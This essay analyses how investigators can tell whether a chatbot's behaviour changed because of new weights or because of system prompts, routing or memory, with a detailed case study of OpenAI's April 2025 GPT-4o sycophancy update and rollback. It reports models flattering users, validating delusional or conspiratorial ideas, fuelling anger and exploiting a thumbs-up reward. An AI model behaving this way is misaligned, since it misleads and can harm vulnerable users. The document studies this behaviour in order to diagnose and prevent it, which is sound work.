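A change confined to one surface can also come from new weights. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna for ordinary chats in ChatGPT. Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the earlier versions under the same names, so OpenAI's safety report for the release, *GPT-5.6* (2026), labels the new versions "August" and the earlier ones "July". OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the new Sol as giving shorter, more focused answers and correcting users when agreement wouldn't help them.

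Some users might find such a model colder. If they tried the same conversation in Codex, they would get the old tone from a model also called GPT-5.6 Sol, and would naturally but wrongly conclude that ChatGPT's system prompt had changed. Checking the release notes is the quickest way to avoid this mistake. In the API, the alias chat-latest is the closest match to the chat version.

Without such notes, an outsider may be unable to tell a new model from a new prompt. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) had chatbots score a pseudo-scientific claim. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it 75 through the API, about the same as three months earlier. Grok's web version had settled at 71 in an earlier round, but now gave it 0 in thirteen of fifteen runs. Only the web scores changed, which could be due to different weights, different instructions or both.

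The model behind an alias can also change during a comparison. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, GPT-5's chat alias showed about ten times as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and escalation, as good behaviour, such as pushing back. When they retested it in October, the ratio had reversed. Comparing the API in August with the app in October would have mixed this change with any difference between the two surfaces.

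### Traits that appear only in some conversations

Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half in the ChatGPT app and half through the API, with the open-weight model Kimi K2 playing the user. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app. It also suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 behaved worse in the app than through the API, but the gap was smaller. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o on both surfaces, about threefold in the app and roughly sixfold or more through the API.

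The exact ratios are uncertain because each model had only 14 conversations on each surface and the human graders agreed only moderately. One possible reason for such gaps is that ChatGPT can pass sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that researchers can't test this routing at scale. They also used temporary chats, so their results don't include the effects of memory.

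In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less afterwards, while GPT-5 did so less at first and most near the end. An investigator who sent only opening messages would have concluded that GPT-5 was less likely to suggest help.

OpenAI found a similar dependence on length when it tested the August version of Sol. On difficult self-harm prompts, the model gave an acceptable final answer 93.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the model it replaced. In long simulated conversations, however, the share of acceptable messages fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI saw no such decline in its experiments with real users and said it would investigate the difference. So if users report a change in long personal conversations, the absence of a change on short API prompts is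 weak evidence that they are wrong.

### A trained trait that a prompt hides

A system prompt can also make a trained trait look like a product change, or hide the trait. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which both happened. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. In ChatGPT, a personality option called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for a playful mentor, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with the option as without it.

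This lopsided pattern seems to reflect a habit that had spread from the Nerdy personality to the model in general, and that the Nerdy prompt made much more visible. OpenAI found that a reward it had used to train the personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. As training went on, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

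GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed this while testing it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress the habit. A comparison of surfaces might then have found few goblins in Codex and wrongly suggested that training hadn't affected the model there. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. Investigators need this test in such cases because if the trait returns without the instruction, it was already in the weights.

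### When an instruction brings out a link in the weights

The hardest case to diagnose is a product-layer change that exposes a link between traits already in the weights. A company might add "Don't flatter the user" to its app's system prompt without retraining the model. The assistant in the app then flatters less but also becomes colder, while its behavior through the API doesn't change. Restoring the old prompt fixes the problem, so the investigator is right to blame the prompt. But the instruction didn't mention warmth, so the model may have turned cold because its weights already linked flattery with warmth.

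Hahm and colleagues created this situation with their invented characters. They used models trained on documents about a character but not on examples of its behaviour. For each character, they wrote three system prompts that asked for the targeted behaviour and mentioned nothing related to the untargeted one, and collected 100 answers with each prompt. The untargeted behaviour appeared in 56% of answers for Acaciawl, 47% for Quanquer and 45% for Ducky. With the same prompts, it never appeared in models that hadn't seen the documents.

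Quanquer, the character who studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity, gives these rates for wanting to conquer humanity:

| | No system prompt | Prompt asking for interest in quantum mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the documents | 0% | 0% |
| Model with the documents | 0% | 47% |

In the crossed design, this is a pure interaction, because neither the documents nor the prompt had any effect alone. Whichever came last caused the change. That is the prompt if the model had already been trained on the documents, or the training if the app already had the prompt. In both cases the link between the traits is in the weights, so knowing what caused the change doesn't tell you where the link is.

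Restoring the old prompt stops the complaint but leaves the link between the traits in place, so later training against flattery could cause the same problem on every surface. Before training, a developer could get some warning of side effects by prompting the current model to flatter less and measuring what else changes. In the study of 24 traits by Hunter and colleagues, spillover from system prompts had a rank correlation of 0.58 with spillover from fine-tuning and 0.52 with spillover from reinforcement learning.

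The warning would be rough. Drift alone predicted the spillover from fine-tuning equally well, so some of the agreement may come from traits that shift easily whatever the target. Examples in the conversation predicted the spillover much less well for the Qwen assistant, with a correlation of 0.16, but the correlation was 0.67 for its base version.

The instruction may also imply a colder tone. "Be blunt" affects both flattery and tone, so a drop in warmth would show little about the weights. The investigator can send several wordings through the API, including an instruction to stay friendly while pointing out flaws, and a control such as "Use shorter sentences". If warmth falls with every wording meant to reduce flattery but not with the control, a link in the weights becomes more plausible. The investigator can then try the same instructions on the old snapshot to see whether the link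 existed before the update.

### Matching the pattern to the next test

| Where the trait changed | Diagnosis it favours | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| On every surface, including the other cloud | New weights, through coupling, direct training or drift | Measure unrelated traits and, with the developer's access, train neutral controls |
| On the provider's own surfaces but not the other cloud | Serving fault or shared classifier, or an older snapshot on the cloud | Match the model names, then repeat over several days and sessions |
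| Only in the chat app | The app's prompt, memory or routing, or a newer model under the same name | Check the release notes, then add the app's prompt to API requests |
| Only in the coding tool | Its prompt, effort setting or handling of history | Run an older version of the tool, or remove the new instructions |
| Through the API but not in one product | A trained trait that the product's prompt hides | Remove the product's instructions, or add them to API requests |
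| Only in long or personal conversations | A trait that short prompts miss, or the effect of memory or routing | Run whole conversations on each surface, with memory on and off |
| Through the API only after adding the app's new instruction | A link in the weights, or an instruction that affects both traits | Vary the wording and try it on the old snapshot |
| On no surface | A change in users, or a fault the tests missed | Ask the people who complained for their logs |

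Thousands of answers are easy to collect through the API, but app answers take longer, so the app sample is often too small to detect a change. Suppose refusals rise from 8% to 12% on both surfaces. With 880 independent answers per version through the API and 200 in the app, the rise would be statistically significant about four times in five through the API but only about one time in four in the app. An investigator who found a significant rise only through the API could easily conclude, wrongly, that the app masked the trait.

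It is safer to test whether the change in the app differs from the change through the API. If refusals really rose by four points through the API and not at all in the app, detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 1,600 independent answers per version on each surface. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 app queries every three hours to avoid burdening the providers. At that pace, collecting the app answers would take about 32 hours for each version.

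## Applying the tests to the GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complained within days that it had begun to flatter them absurdly. OpenAI agreed, withdrew the update, and described the update's training and testing in unusual detail. The complaint was correct, and according to OpenAI, the new weights were the main cause. It is much harder to establish whether the sycophancy came from coupling between two traits.

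### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI announced at the time that the update changed when GPT-4o saves memories, improved its science and mathematics, and made it steer conversations more actively towards useful results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that the model's personality was better. None of this gave users a reason to look for flattery, so expectation is a poor explanation for the first complaints. It could explain some of the later ones, because screenshots were spreading by then.

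*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a gag product that ChatGPT called genius and worth a $30,000 investment. OpenAI found that, besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

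OpenAI watched early usage for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying users (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025).

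### Why the tests before launch looked good

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing how they responded. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of the version that became the April update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

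People often like flattery, so a more sycophantic model will probably do well in an A/B test. The A/B result probably measured what users liked accurately, but it was not evidence against sycophancy. Choosing the winner may have made the problem worse. If five candidates differed in sycophancy only by chance, and popularity had a 0.5 correlation with sycophancy, the most popular candidate would on average be about 0.6 standard deviations more sycophantic than a typical one. This could happen even if none of the five had been trained to flatter.

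The offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good too, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet added this work to the approval process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

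Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy in HH. If so, the team noticed sycophancy without seeing any public complaints, which makes its judgement better evidence than the same judgement from a user a week later. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users in the A/B tests had liked it.

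Public complaints can reveal a problem that an A/B test misses because many more people are using the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in a thousand disliked the new personality enough to post about it, that would be 500,000 people, but an A/B test with 10,000 users would include only ten of them, and their dislike would hardly affect the average. The complaints still couldn't show how common the problem was or how most users felt. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said some users had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-filled personality.

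Users were also less reliable about the cause. One person in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* concluded that the company had trained the model to flatter people so that they would stay longer and pay. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, doesn't accept that OpenAI did this deliberately and attributes it to an error in training and evaluation.

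### What outsiders could have tested

Outsiders could not replay prompts on pinned snapshots. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported on launch day that the update was available only in ChatGPT, not through the API, and OpenAI withdrew it three days later. The previous version, from late March, was available through the API as chatgpt-4o-latest. In the March announcement, copied to a forum as *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), OpenAI promised to bring that version's improvements to a dated model within weeks. But Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found no dated snapshot of GPT-4o newer than the one from November 2024. The alias is gone too, so outsiders can no longer query the March version either.

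An outsider would have learned little from comparing surfaces either, because the app had both a newer model and its own system prompt. OpenAI's staff first blamed the prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, who works on model design there, said the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had found an "antidote". *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) gives the old and new text, which other people had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". The new one replaced this with an instruction to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery.

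The patch deleted an instruction to adapt to the user and added one against flattery. The added instruction could suppress a trait that came from training, so an improvement after the patch would not show that the old prompt was at fault. OpenAI later confirmed that the deleted line hadn't caused the problem, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

The patch may also have removed only the most obvious flattery. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety testing at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that telling a model not to be sycophantic might teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". A test of the patch should therefore include users who insist on something false as well as those who share a poem they wrote.

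### Four combinations in one week

The effects of the patch and the rollback could have been separated, because within a week ChatGPT went through all four combinations needed for a crossed design.

| Period in 2025 | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | March version | Old |
| 25–27 April | April version | Old |
| From late on 27 April until the rollback reached the user | April version | New |
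| After the rollback | March version | New, if OpenAI kept it |

An investigator who had sent the same requests in each period could have estimated the effects of the weights, the prompt and their interaction. A better comparison was possible on Tuesday 29 April, when some paying users still had the April weights and free users already had the March weights, presumably with the same new prompt. Identical requests sent from both kinds of account that day would have isolated the effect of the weights, provided that memory and other settings matched.

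The table assumes that the prompt didn't change at launch. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's account, points out that the update could have included prompt changes. Dated conversations that users saved that week might still help, especially those with short requests that several people sent in different periods. But people mostly saved the funniest answers, so the sample would exaggerate the flattery in the second period.

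OpenAI gives no sycophancy scores for any of the four combinations and says only that the rollback restored "more balanced" behaviour. The March version was also a flawed baseline. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the version OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users who still found ChatGPT too flattering after the rollback could therefore have been right, even if the rollback had removed everything the April update added.

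### Missing measurements

Independent measurements came too late for the April version. VentureBeat's report on the rollback mentions syco-bench, a new sycophancy test by the developer Tim Duffy, but gives no scores for that version. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler asked what sycophancy tests would have shown and whether the rollback had worked. Tests run after the rollback can measure how sycophantic the restored model is, but they can't show how much worse the April version was without its answers to the same prompts, collected before the rollback.

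*M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on misbehaving AI models, attributes the sycophancy to the April model's training and rules out the product layer. It relies on OpenAI's public statements, so its agreement with OpenAI isn't independent confirmation.

At least one outside observation didn't depend on anyone judging the model's tone. The AI researcher Connor Leahy said that when the update arrived, he began receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" per day as usual. One would expect this if ChatGPT had started telling people that their theories were brilliant. But this was his impression of his own inbox, and he called it purely anecdotal.

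OpenAI measured capability, helpfulness and safety before launch but published no scores, saying the improvements were hard to quantify. Without those scores, outsiders can't tell whether sycophancy changed much more than unrelated traits or whether the whole personality shifted. User memory also sometimes made the flattery worse, so some users may have seen worse flattery than others using the same model weights.

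### Was sycophancy trained or coupled?

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

On one reading, the new reward trained sycophancy directly. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. If people gave more thumbs up to answers that praised them, training rewarded the model for praising them, even though nobody at OpenAI had chosen flattery as a goal. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the message and rates the answer, as is usually the case with thumbs ratings. Lambert also thinks the thumbs reward was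 probably too easy for the model to exploit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at the company similarly concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

The other reading is that the update coupled two traits, so that training for an agreeable personality may have brought sycophancy with it, as training for warmth did in controlled experiments that used no thumbs data. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described adjustments meant to make the default personality "more intuitive and effective". The best evidence is the March version, which OpenAI had presented as more intuitive and collaborative. It was already too sycophantic, although OpenAI says it added the thumbs reward only in April.

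That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the March version may also have learned from ratings that favoured agreement. OpenAI's two accounts are hard to reconcile on this point. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs data as one of the signals it uses to teach its models and doesn't suggest that this was new. In the second, it says that the April update introduced an additional reward based on this data. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had collected the data for years but apparently not used it this way before. If earlier versions had already learned from thumbs data in some other way, direct training could explain the March version as well.

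Direct training is the better-supported explanation for the April increase in sycophancy. The reward was new and was known to favour agreement, and OpenAI employees identified the weight given to liked answers as the cause. But OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part", and it has not published the experiments behind it.

### How harmless changes could combine

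OpenAI also said that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Simple arithmetic shows how such changes could still produce sycophancy together. Let w be the weight of the main reward and 1 − w the weight of user feedback. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a plain one on the main reward and two points higher on user feedback. The net reward for flattery is then

−w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − 3w.

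At w = 0.8, flattery lowers the model's score by 0.4 points, so training discourages it. If one change reduces w to 0.7, flattery still lowers the score by 0.1. If a second change reduces w to 0.6, flattery raises the score by 0.2, and training begins to encourage it. A model trained with either change alone would pass a sycophancy test, and removing either change from the full update would make the problem disappear, as with two prompt lines that have an effect only together.

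### The training runs that would decide it

The two readings make different predictions about sycophancy, measured against the March version.

| Training run | If the reward trained sycophancy directly | If an agreeable personality brought it along |
|---|---|---|
| Full update without the feedback reward | Little change | Rises, if other personality training remains |
| Personality changes alone, without the feedback reward | Little change | Rises |
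| Feedback reward alone | Rises | Rises, if the reward also makes the model more agreeable |
| Memory or fresher data alone | Little change | Little change |
| Full update, with a feedback reward that gives equally warm answers the same score whether or not they flatter | Little change, though warmth may rise | Rises with warmth |

Training with the feedback reward alone can't distinguish between the explanations, because users may have rewarded warmth and flattery together. Removing that reward from the full update would also be ambiguous. If the sycophancy disappeared, the reward would have been necessary, but it could have acted either by rewarding flattery directly or by making the model more agreeable in general. The last run in the table separates these possibilities by removing the direct reward for flattery and keeping the reward for warmth.

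Testing every combination of three changes takes eight models, each trained several times to allow for random variation, and OpenAI listed more than three changes. Only OpenAI has the weights, data and reward signals to do this for the April model. But it usually tests many small adjustments independently before combining them, so it may already have some of the models. If it kept those versions, it could test them for sycophancy without any new training.

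An even easier test would be to use the feedback reward to score pairs of equally warm answers, only one of which flatters the user. OpenAI did something similar when it found that a reward for a playful personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. If the flattering answers consistently scored higher, that would be strong evidence of direct training, though it wouldn't rule out some coupling as well.

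Outsiders could study the mechanism by training one copy of an open-weight model on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts and another copy on other people's ratings of the same answers. More sycophancy in the first copy would support Schulman's suggestion, but it wouldn't show what happened in GPT-4o.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its approval process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and fuller explanations of updates. In its first post, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. But *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* objects that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs data as a reward.

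OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record another rollback on 6 June 2025. The company withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The version was supposed to improve the length of answers, so this looks more like an unexpected side effect of a targeted fix than the GPT-4o case does. But the length of the answers may be enough to explain the increase in flags. If the new version wrote longer answers, each one contained more text to flag, and OpenAI didn't say whether flags also rose for answers of the same length.

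The notes have since become more useful to an investigator. In January 2026, OpenAI labelled a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality as a system prompt update. People trying to explain the flattery in 2025 lacked that kind of information. Updates also reach developers sooner. According to OpenAI's API changelog, the chat aliases changed on the same day as ChatGPT's Instant models on 10 February, 16 March and 28 May 2026. An outsider could have tested each of those updates through the API on its first day, but only by comparing the new answers with ones saved before the update.
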